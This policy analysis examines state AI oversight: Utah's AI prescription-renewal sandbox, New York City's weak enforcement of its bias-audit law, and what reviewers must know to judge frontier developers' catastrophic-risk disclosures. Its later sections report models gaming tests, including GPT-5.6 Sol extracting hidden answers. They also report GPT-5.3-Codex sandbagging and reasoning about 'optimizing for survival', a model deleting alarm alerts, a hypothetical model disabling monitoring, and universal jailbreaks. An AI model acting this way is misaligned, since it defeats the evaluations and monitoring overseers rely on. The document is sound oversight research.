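About three months into Doctronic's trial, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its software and doctors disagreed, none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk." An outside red team had found potential weaknesses under adversarial use. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and let the trial continue.

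TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives five-month figures for the pilot. For every 100 requests, the software recommended renewal in 72 and passed the other 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a lab result, before approving the other 6. They thought the software had been too cautious in about 9 of the 28 requests it passed on. The 6 renewals that needed more information matter most for the decision to reduce review, because in the second phase they would have reached a pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

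The evidence is thin. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors made the judgments, although the office has started an independent review. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250 in the first phase, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80, at the usual 95% confidence level. The same result in the second phase would lower that limit to about 1 in 330.

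By then the Utah Medical Licensing Board had asked the office to suspend the trial, in a letter that Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* dates to April 20, 2026. The board complained that nobody had consulted it before the agreement and that prescription renewals require clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The office refused because a doctor was still reviewing every refill (Utah Office of AI Policy, 2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for stronger safeguards.

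The office did change the trial. It had originally planned for the trial to advance after 250 patients in total. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. If, hypothetically, 240 of the first 250 renewals had been for blood pressure pills and 10 for blood thinners, the doctors would have learned almost nothing about how the software handles blood thinners, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding. Under the old rule, both groups would still have moved to lighter review together.

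It also removed butalbital and flecainide from the drug list. Butalbital is a barbiturate that can cause dependence, and flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. The office's FAQ does not explain the removals, but a doctor could have questioned both drugs just by reading the list, which supports the board's complaint that it should have seen the agreement first. The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

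In May the office considered another objection, that the software cannot see the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the benefits of access with the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. This is a sensible way to judge a safeguard, because software can match a busy clinic without being perfect, but this method requires knowing how well the clinic performs.

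### Stricter agreements and the 2026 amendments

The later agreements set numerical requirements. Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors in its first phase, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Nolla Health's software, which can diagnose acne and issue a first prescription for it, must not miss any "hard stops," conditions that bar the software from prescribing to a patient. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes Nolla's trial as one of three that the office announced in October 2026.

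| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Renews existing prescriptions | Renews existing prescriptions | Diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes topical drugs |
| First phase | A doctor reviews each renewal before release; originally 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | A doctor reviews 250 requests before release | Two doctors review every prescription before release |
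| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original contract | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Second phase | Doctors review 1,000 patients' renewals afterward | Doctors review 1,000 requests afterward; over 99% agreement needed | Doctors review every case afterward |
| Third phase | 5–10% sample each month | Random sample each month | Sample of at least 10% |

On its face, Doctronic's 91% would fail both tests. But the office told the medical board that doctors agreed with Doctronic's software about as often as they agreed with each other. If that is right, and if the agreement rates measure the same thing, a human doctor might struggle to reach 98%. Setting a threshold therefore requires deciding what counts as disagreement as well as choosing a number.

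The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), or H.B. 320, took effect on May 6, 2026. Its biggest change is a requirement to audit participants regularly during their agreements. Each agreement must now specify the reporting needed for the audits and the disclosures that consumers receive, and the head of the regulating agency must sign it. The bill also allows two 12-month extensions instead of one, so a trial can last three years. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and any continuation required a decision by the office.

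H.B. 320 also created joint interpretation agreements, in which the state clarifies how a law applies to an AI product. A company that only needs to know whether its product is legal can use one instead of asking for a waiver.

The amendments removed the office's duties to work with participants on benchmarks and to write rules on participants' data use and cybersecurity. They also provided no money for the audits.

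How much the audits add depends on where the data comes from. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, they use the reporting built into each agreement. A company that left a bad case out of its report might therefore also leave it out of the audit. The office says that it verifies the key figures and uses patients' own accounts. The company does not control those accounts or the information that pharmacists provide. For the newer trials that diagnose and treat patients, the office also has outside firms review logs of the software's decisions and test its safeguards.

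### How much would help with a frontier developer?

Utah's Office of AI Policy decides how much evidence justifies less human review. A developer makes a similar decision when it sets the thresholds in its frontier framework. Among the capacities that states have built for consumer AI, this one is unusually close to judging whether safeguards are adequate, which SB 53 mostly doesn't require attorneys general to do.

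Someone who had worked on Doctronic's trial would have good questions about a frontier developer's risk summary. They would ask what result would have delayed the release, whether the company's own staff scored the tests, whether a reassuring average hides a risk that the developer barely tested, and what disagreements there were. Asking these questions doesn't take much knowledge of biology or cybersecurity, but judging the answers would.

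The office would lose its bargaining power with frontier developers, however. Doctronic handed over data and accepted limits because it needed permission that Utah could withdraw. A frontier developer needs no permission from a state to train or release a model, so it has little reason to let a state red-team one. The agencies in New York and Illinois can negotiate how often a developer reports on internal-use risk, but they cannot hold back a release to get better evidence. If a frontier developer wanted relief from a Utah rule, the agreement would cover the product, such as a medical chatbot, and not the underlying model's ability to help with a weapon.

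The Doctronic trial was also much easier to design than a test of a frontier model for catastrophic risk. The software does one job, with a fixed list of drugs, and a doctor can usually tell whether a renewal was reasonable. Mistakes tend to surface in ordinary use, through a lab result, a pharmacist or a sick patient. A frontier model has no fixed list of uses, and a test for catastrophic risk has to show what the model could do before anyone has used it that way. Utah can tighten its refill rules after the first bad outcomes, but waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of the test.

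In weighing the red-team report on a refill service, the office could reasonably give more weight to typical users than to people trying to break the system, because a patient who tricks the software mostly endangers themselves. With a frontier model, people trying to break the system may be the main danger, so an office that applied the same reasoning to a frontier developer could dismiss the most important finding.

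Utah's approach to incidents would transfer better. In the trials that diagnose and treat patients, a company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours and immediately return to full human review. The frontier acts give developers longer to report most incidents and don't require them to pause the model in the meantime. A legislature could apply Utah's rule to frontier developers, but it would have to write the rule into law because those developers don't have to sign a contract with the state.

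The office has to both protect the public and foster innovation, and it needs companies to volunteer for its trials. It says that a trial is not an endorsement, but Busse, who runs the department above it, told KSL that Doctronic's system would "probably be more thorough" than what physicians do. An agency that depends on volunteers may find it hard to investigate them, which is one reason to keep the power to sue in a different agency.

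### Utah's frontier bill

Utah's legislature considered a frontier AI bill of its own in 2026, but it did not become law. KSL reported while the bill was pending that H.B. 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of frontier models to publish child protection plans and protect whistleblowers, with civil penalties of up to $3 million. KSL described the bill as independent of the state's AI initiative and did not name an enforcing agency.

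The child protection plans would have combined the two kinds of law by applying to frontier developers but addressing harms that reach children one at a time, through conversations that parents can read and report. Utah's consumer protection division could have learned of a failure the way it learns of other problems, and the AI office's experience with ElizaChat would have helped that office judge a plan. Neither agency would have gained a comparable way to check a claim about biological weapons. The AI office would also have needed new powers from the legislature to collect the penalties.

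## How well have states reviewed AI impact assessments and bias audits?

Utah's office could ask for a company's data because it could offer a waiver in return. Most enforcers have nothing to offer, so they depend on what companies write about their own systems, mainly in impact assessments and bias audits. Frontier AI laws require similar documents, in which a company describes its system, names the risks and explains what it has done about them. In both cases, an official has to decide whether to believe the company. An agency that had read hundreds of impact assessments would be better prepared to review a frontier framework, but no state agency is publicly known to have read that many. The best evidence comes from New York City, where one department enforced a bias audit law and state auditors later checked its work.

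### Who writes an assessment, and when a state sees it

The company that uses an AI system usually writes the impact assessment, with help from the vendor that built it. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the employer would describe what the tool is for, what it takes in and produces, how the employer measured its accuracy, which applicants it might treat unfairly, and what the employer does about that. A bias audit covers less. An outside auditor calculates how often the tool favors people from each group.

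Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to complete impact assessments every year and to notify the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature replaced the act before it took effect, so the attorney general never had an assessment under it to review.

The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), doesn't require an impact assessment. Developers must tell the companies that use their software about its intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and limitations, but they don't have to tell the state. Developers and these companies must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years, and the attorney general could demand them in an investigation. Version numbers and copies of notices would show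 which software a company was running and what it told people, but the records wouldn't necessarily include any analysis of who might be harmed.

The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated that the attorney general's office would need 0.4 of a full-time lawyer for one year to write the law's rules, and no extra staff after that. Complaints under the law will compete with the office's other consumer complaints. The note also reports that on April 27, 2026, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the 2024 act, or any law amending it, until the rules are finished and the court has ruled in x.AI's suit. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must tell the legislature each year how many cases the office filed and how many companies it gave time to fix a violation. That requirement expires at the start of 2030, so it will probably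 produce only two reports.

Most of the roughly 20 states with general privacy laws require companies to write a similar document, usually called a data protection assessment, before activities such as selling personal data or profiling people in ways that could harm them. In Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut, the attorney general can demand an assessment, but companies don't file them routinely, and the statutes keep them confidential. No attorney general seems to have published how many assessments the office has requested or read. Some offices may have read a few in investigations that never became public.

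Regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law alongside the attorney general, took effect on January 1, 2026. They require a business to assess the risks before certain activities, including using automated technology to make a significant decision about someone's job, housing, credit, education or health care. The assessment must weigh the benefits against the harm to people's privacy and describe the safeguards. For an automated decision, it must also explain the system's logic and limitations. Businesses have until December 31, 2027, to assess activities already under way when the rules took effect, and the first filings to the agency are due on April 1, 2028.

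Those filings will contain little detail. A business will report how many assessments it did and what kinds of activity and data they covered, and an executive will attest to the filing under penalty of perjury. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full assessment, which the business must hand over within 30 days. In April 2028 the agency will therefore have a list of companies that say they did assessments, and its staff will have to decide whose full assessments to request.

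### Local Law 144 and the missing audits

New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, has a longer record. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer must post a summary of its yearly bias audit on its website but doesn't have to send it to the department.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. Under the department's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. If two employers buy the same ranking software, and one tells its recruiters to treat the score as the most important factor while the other tells them to treat it as one of several equal factors, only the first needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use, and a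 rejected applicant has no way to check.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) used a search of 391 employers' websites to try to find out how many had complied. In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the companies sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not represent employers of, say, warehouse workers.

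The 95% of employers without a posted audit didn't necessarily break the law. Some might use no automated tool, or might have decided that their tool falls outside the definition. Others might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer violated the law. They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply, which may be the clearest documented benefit of the law.

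An employer whose audit goes badly has good reason not to post it. Under a federal rule of thumb, a tool is suspect when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A posted audit showing such a gap could help someone sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the city's law would cost at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), and a discrimination suit can cost much more.

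Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected fell below four-fifths. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and some described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This is decent evidence that employers mostly publish favorable results, although the researchers couldn't prove it.

### What the posted audits contained

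*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) searched for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116 in 44 reports. The work took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers also overwrote old audits by posting each new one at the same web address.

Many of the audits couldn't support a conclusion about bias. The law allows an auditor to use "test data" when there aren't enough records of real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores come out about the same for every group, so that audit would have made any tool look fair.

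Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues estimated that 70% of the reported ratios could fall below four-fifths if the unknown applicants all belonged to whichever group was being measured. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, 28% could.

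A reviewer who checked only for compliance would accept many of these defects. The law lets auditors leave out applicants of unknown race or sex, as long as they report how many they left out. Other defects were clear violations that a reviewer could have caught with a checklist. For example, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date an employer first used the tool in 86% of the audits, although the law requires employers to disclose it.

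Outside auditors weren't a reliable check either. One firm said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. This matters for Illinois because its frontier act will rely on outside auditors.

### What the state's auditors found

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 through June 2025 "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

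The auditors started with the complaint system, since the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. They called 311, the city's general help line, with test complaints about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The department received very few complaints and had never looked into why. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's where the two overlap.

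The auditors also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies that had posted audits. The department had found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the public posting. One company may account for several of these. Nobody has fully investigated them, so some may turn out not to be violations. But even if only half are real, the department missed most of them.

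The 32 companies were also an easy group to review. The department found their names in publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had posted something, unlike most employers in the Cornell sample. The review therefore left out the employers most likely to be hiding a bad result.

The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" that set out how to examine a company, and it could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. According to DLA Piper, the auditors found that the department used neither when deciding whether these companies had broken the law.

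It is less clear how far the department could have gone on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely tried it. The auditors are probably right, at least about reviewing what employers post. The department had already reviewed 32 companies that it found through research rather than complaints, and it cited limited resources when defending its approach.

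The department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training and more use of the technology office. It also said it would interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors found, though it said it might look at some of them.

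The department also said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it would have had little evidence of whether violations were common or rare, because employers can decide privately that the law doesn't apply to them and the help line was losing most of the test complaints. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, but the study isn't designed to find out which employers are breaking Local Law 144.

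### Which failures would recur with frontier developers?

A weak statute, an enforcer that waited for complaints, and a lack of technical skill all contributed to New York City's record. These problems would carry over to frontier AI laws to different degrees.

The biggest weakness in the city's statute, that employers decide whether it covers them, would mostly disappear under the frontier acts. A company can hardly hide that its revenue is above the acts' threshold, and outside researchers publish estimates of the computing used to train major models. New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register. The city's department had to find the employers that used covered tools among thousands that might have. An official in Sacramento could check in an afternoon whether each large developer has posted a framework, and a missing one would clearly be a violation.

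Null compliance would also occur with incident reports, however. Suppose that a model turns off part of its developer's monitoring during internal use, and engineers catch it the same day. The developer has to file a report only if it decides both that the model was deceiving it and that the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agency that receives no incident reports for a year won't know whether nothing happened, the developer read the definition narrowly, or someone concealed an incident. California's privacy agency will have a similar problem in 2028 with businesses that file nothing.

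Like Local Law 144, the frontier acts set no minimum standard, and companies under both have a reason to avoid producing embarrassing numbers. A large frontier developer can't lawfully skip its transparency report the way an employer can quietly decide that it needs no audit, but it can choose which tests to run and how to summarize them. Any selective reporting would therefore probably be within the report, and a reviewer would have to notice what was left out, which is harder than noticing that a report doesn't exist.

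Waiting for complaints would work even worse for catastrophic risk, since the public can't see when a developer skips a test. But agencies that receive frontier filings don't need to wait for complaints, because the filings arrive on a schedule. If ten companies qualified as large developers and reported on internal use every three months, a state would receive 40 summaries a year, plus any reports that came with new models. One person could read all of that, although reading it carefully would take much longer.

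The risk is that regulators won't read the filings carefully. The city reviewed documents from only 32 companies and still found just one problem, so having few filings does not guarantee a good review. The department's excuse about resources would be weaker for a frontier office, especially in New York and Illinois, where developers will pay part of the cost. The excuse would be stronger if a legislature funded the work the way Colorado funded its new AI law.

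New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 is limited evidence about consumer agencies' technical skill, because the department failed to consult the specialists it had before skill became the limiting factor. Checking whether an employer posted its audit, or whether the auditor was independent, takes care more than expertise. An agency overseeing frontier developers could similarly check whether a framework addresses all ten required subjects, whether a transparency report appeared by the release date, and whether a framework changed without the required notice. Consumer enforcers should be able to do these checks well, although New York City's department did similar ones badly. The agency would need to save dated copies of every document in case the originals are overwritten.

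It is unclear how much the city's specialists would have added. City & State (2026) reported in August on another review by the Comptroller, which criticized the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. The Comptroller had also found in 2025 that New York State lacked an effective framework for governing AI in its own agencies. Both reviews concern governments' own use of AI, so they are only weak evidence of how well either government could review companies' systems.

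Finding the deeper defects in the audits, such as random scores and missing applicants, required people who understood statistics and asked where the numbers came from. Asking that question would also help in reviewing frontier filings. But every bias audit under Local Law 144 reports the same kind of ratio, so a reviewer can spot odd results by comparing employers' audits. Frontier filings have no such common measure, so a reviewer would need to know much more about each one.

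The city also had a lot of free help. Researchers found the employers, archived the audits and identified their flaws, and the Comptroller then checked the city's enforcement. The Comptroller could do the same for New York's frontier office, which will sit inside a state agency. Outside researchers can also study published frameworks and transparency reports, and with so few developers they will probably read them closely. But they won't see the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, so a mistake by the agency's reviewers there could easily go unnoticed.

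## What must a reviewer know to judge a catastrophic-risk disclosure?

A checklist like the one New York City's reviewers needed would catch only some of the defects in a catastrophic-risk disclosure. These disclosures mostly report the results of technical tests, which a reviewer has to interpret. The reviewer has to judge whether the disclosure is complete, whether it is true, and whether the safeguards it describes are adequate. These are separate questions, because a developer can describe ineffective safeguards completely and truthfully.

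### What the statutes let a state enforce

A state can enforce completeness. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit "a compliant document," and the act lists what each document must contain. A missing subject is easy to spot, but a definition can also leave a gap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last revised before SB 53 passed, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Catastrophic risk under SB 53 starts at just over 50 people or $1 billion. A lawyer with no knowledge of machine learning could compare the two definitions and ask how OpenAI manages a risk to 500 people. OpenAI may have a good answer, since it writes that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

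SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail. A developer could write that it tested a model for biological risk and found the results acceptable, then argue that it had summarized both the assessment and the results. The wording of New York's RAISE Act is a little stricter. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the RAISE Act, as summarized by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York's new office can also write rules, so it could define what counts as detail.

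A state can also enforce truthfulness, within the limits of the good-faith defense. SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so reporting an accurate number can be a violation if the developer leaves out what a reader needs to interpret it. A reviewer must know what the disclosure should have included to spot such an omission.

The developer judges whether its own safeguards are adequate, and the state can challenge that judgment only if the developer has promised a certain level of safety. In its framework, OpenAI promises that models with dangerous capabilities will have "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before release. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI broke this promise by releasing a model with weak safeguards, but would have to prove that they were weak.

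### Should the law set a minimum standard?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but a bad model for federal law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* argues that a company could comply while announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company could also abandon a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. If a company found a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, SB 53 would not itself require the company to reduce that risk. ARI also objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

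ARI preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. That version would have required reasonable safety protocols and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The 2026 amendments replaced these duties with disclosure rules like California's, so none of the three states now imposes such duties.

Supporters reply that disclosure has to come first because nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard. Governor Newsom took a similar view when he vetoed the stricter California bill in 2024. In a passage quoted in a California Assembly committee analysis, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but objected to rules "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 drew on its principles. The legislature found that major developers already published frameworks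 voluntarily, but that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. Lawfare gives xAI as an example, since it had been criticized for opaque safety testing and must now publish under SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that supporters see the act as a critical first step.

The supporters are right that a standard would be hard to write now. A rule requiring "reasonable" safeguards would make judges decide questions that specialists haven't settled. But disclosures can lead to a standard only if someone at the state learns from them, and SB 53 doesn't assign that job. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of the models and companies that the act covers. The experts Newsom convened also warned, in a passage ARI quotes, that "transparency alone is insufficient" without independent verification.

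### Two results and two reviewers

Two invented examples show how different the reviewer's task can be. In the first, a hiring tool considers 200 men and 150 women and selects 80 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.5, well below the four-fifths guideline. The tool would have had to select 48 women to meet it. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times. A reviewer who has taken an introductory statistics course can work this out from the four numbers. The employer may still argue that the job justifies the gap.

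In the second, a frontier developer tests whether a model can complete a dangerous task, such as planning the production of a toxin. The model fails all 30 attempts, and the developer reports that it cannot do the task.

If a model fails a task 30 times in a row, a reviewer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 9.5%. A model that succeeded 9.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 30 attempts, because 0.905 multiplied by itself 30 times is about 0.05. At a 9.5% success rate, someone who tried ten times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would need about 300 failures in a row to lower the upper limit to 1%.

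A statistician who had never seen a language model could do that calculation. The harder problem is that the 9.5% limit applies only to the model version, prompts, tools and time the testers used, while a catastrophic-risk test is meant to find out what a model could do for someone more skilled or more patient. Someone with a better prompt might succeed half the time, and the 30 failures would provide no evidence against it. The hiring reviewer doesn't have this problem, because the tool has already made its decisions about real applicants and the reviewer only has to count them.

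### How hard the testers tried

A reviewer therefore needs to know enough about elicitation to tell how hard the testers tried. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, published in February 2026 with a model built for programming, has several good examples. A system card is a developer's report on a new model, and SB 53 accepts one as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

OpenAI tested the model on 15 simulated attacks against computer networks, running each one 16 times. It recorded a pass if at least one run succeeded, so a pass could mean anywhere from one success to 16. The model passed 12 scenarios and failed 3. Failing all 16 runs is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 17%.

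The card also describes outside tests. Irregular, a security company, gave the model up to 1,000 turns for each challenge. When the model gave up or asked for hints, Irregular's testers restarted it and made it continue. Less persistent testers would have recorded some of those runs as failures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, so a one-hour test would have missed some of what it could do.

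Testers' skill also matters when they try to break a model's safeguards. OpenAI's recruits spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to answer forbidden requests, and found six that fully worked. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one in about 10 hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. The two exercises used different methods, so the hours aren't strictly comparable. But OpenAI also found that its more skilled groups found jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent more time and reported none. A developer that writes "our testers found no jailbreak in 200 hours" may have strong safeguards or weak testers, so a reviewer would have to ask who the testers were.

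### Which version they tested

Developers keep training a model after they start testing it, so test results may apply to a version that nobody will use. People recruited by OpenAI tested its safeguards on earlier models, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, rather than on GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disclosed this and thought the newer model would probably not change the results much, which is plausible but untested.

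A model's test results might depend a lot on which version was tested. UK AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The earlier version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, and the later version in 6 of 10. A developer that tested only the earlier version would have reported half the later version's success rate.

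A careful reviewer would also notice that each version had only ten runs. If the two versions were equally capable, the later one would still beat the earlier one by at least this much about 18% of the time. The results suggest that the later version was better at attacking networks, but they don't establish it. A reviewer who didn't know this might accuse a developer of hiding an improvement that was only luck, or let a developer dismiss a real improvement as luck.

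SB 53 also requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The developer's framework describes how it decides whether a change is substantial. A developer could therefore release an update that is better at cyberattacks without a new report, if the change was not substantial under its own criteria. To object, a state would have to show that the developer had misapplied those criteria.

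### Models that cheat or recognize the test

The tests also depend on how the model behaves during them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one software task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

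| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots. The lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

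If a developer published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would be reporting an accurate number from an independent evaluator's usual method. The figure would still mislead readers, because they wouldn't know that the evaluator didn't trust it. An attorney general could make a reasonable claim under the ban on misleading statements, but only if someone in the office knew enough to ask how the testers had treated cheating.

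METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgment is sensible, but this independent evaluation rested partly on the developer's own numbers.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which testers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about biology or chemistry, and it documented cases where the model's reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. In the 30-attempt example, a sandbagging model could fail every time and then succeed for the first user who asked. OpenAI's framework has a reasonable rule that testers should either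 use methods that overcome sandbagging or assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. A reviewer could check whether the developer followed that rule, but would need to understand the tests to judge whether the limit was conservative.

To detect this behavior, testers often read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI gave METR access to the raw version, which showed substantial awareness of the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehavior. If METR observes much less misbehavior in future models, it might become more worried, since those models may have learned to hide it. A consumer lawyer used to treating fewer complaints about a product as good news would sometimes be wrong to treat a drop in observed misbehavior the same way.

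### What a specialist would notice

To judge some results, a reviewer must know the dangerous subject itself. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, the model has to break into a network without setting off too many alarms. In early runs, it set off the alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. OpenAI considered this an unintended flaw in the test and fixed it. The model then failed, and the system card records the result as a failure.

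OpenAI disclosed all of this, and fixing the flaw was a fair way to measure the intended skill. But real networks also have keys in log files, and OpenAI called the behavior realistic. A security specialist might therefore care more about the early success than the recorded failure, while a reviewer without that background would probably look no further than the table.

OpenAI's framework treats a model as highly capable in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A reviewer therefore has to know what a novice could already do with a search engine and a textbook. The statutes' definition of catastrophic risk similarly excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. If a developer argued that its model only repeats published protocols, a biologist would have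 to judge whether the model also supplied the troubleshooting advice that those protocols leave out.

### The Midas Project's claim against OpenAI

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 involved both plain reading and technical judgment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

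OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "High" cyber capability. At that level, its framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment." The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It believed the model lacked this ability. It also admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

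A lawyer can assess the wording alone. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework, in a column that describes the risks of High cyber capability. The next column lists the required safeguards without that condition. OpenAI can argue that the condition carries over because the safeguards exist to address the risks listed beside them. That reading is possible, but the Midas Project's is more natural. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, also thought the documents were clear.

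If the Midas Project is right about the wording, the state would need little technical evidence. OpenAI wrote in the system card that its monitoring of internal use reviewed the model's work only afterward, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. The monitoring covered all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which suggests large-scale deployment. The good-faith defense would not cover a failure to follow the framework.

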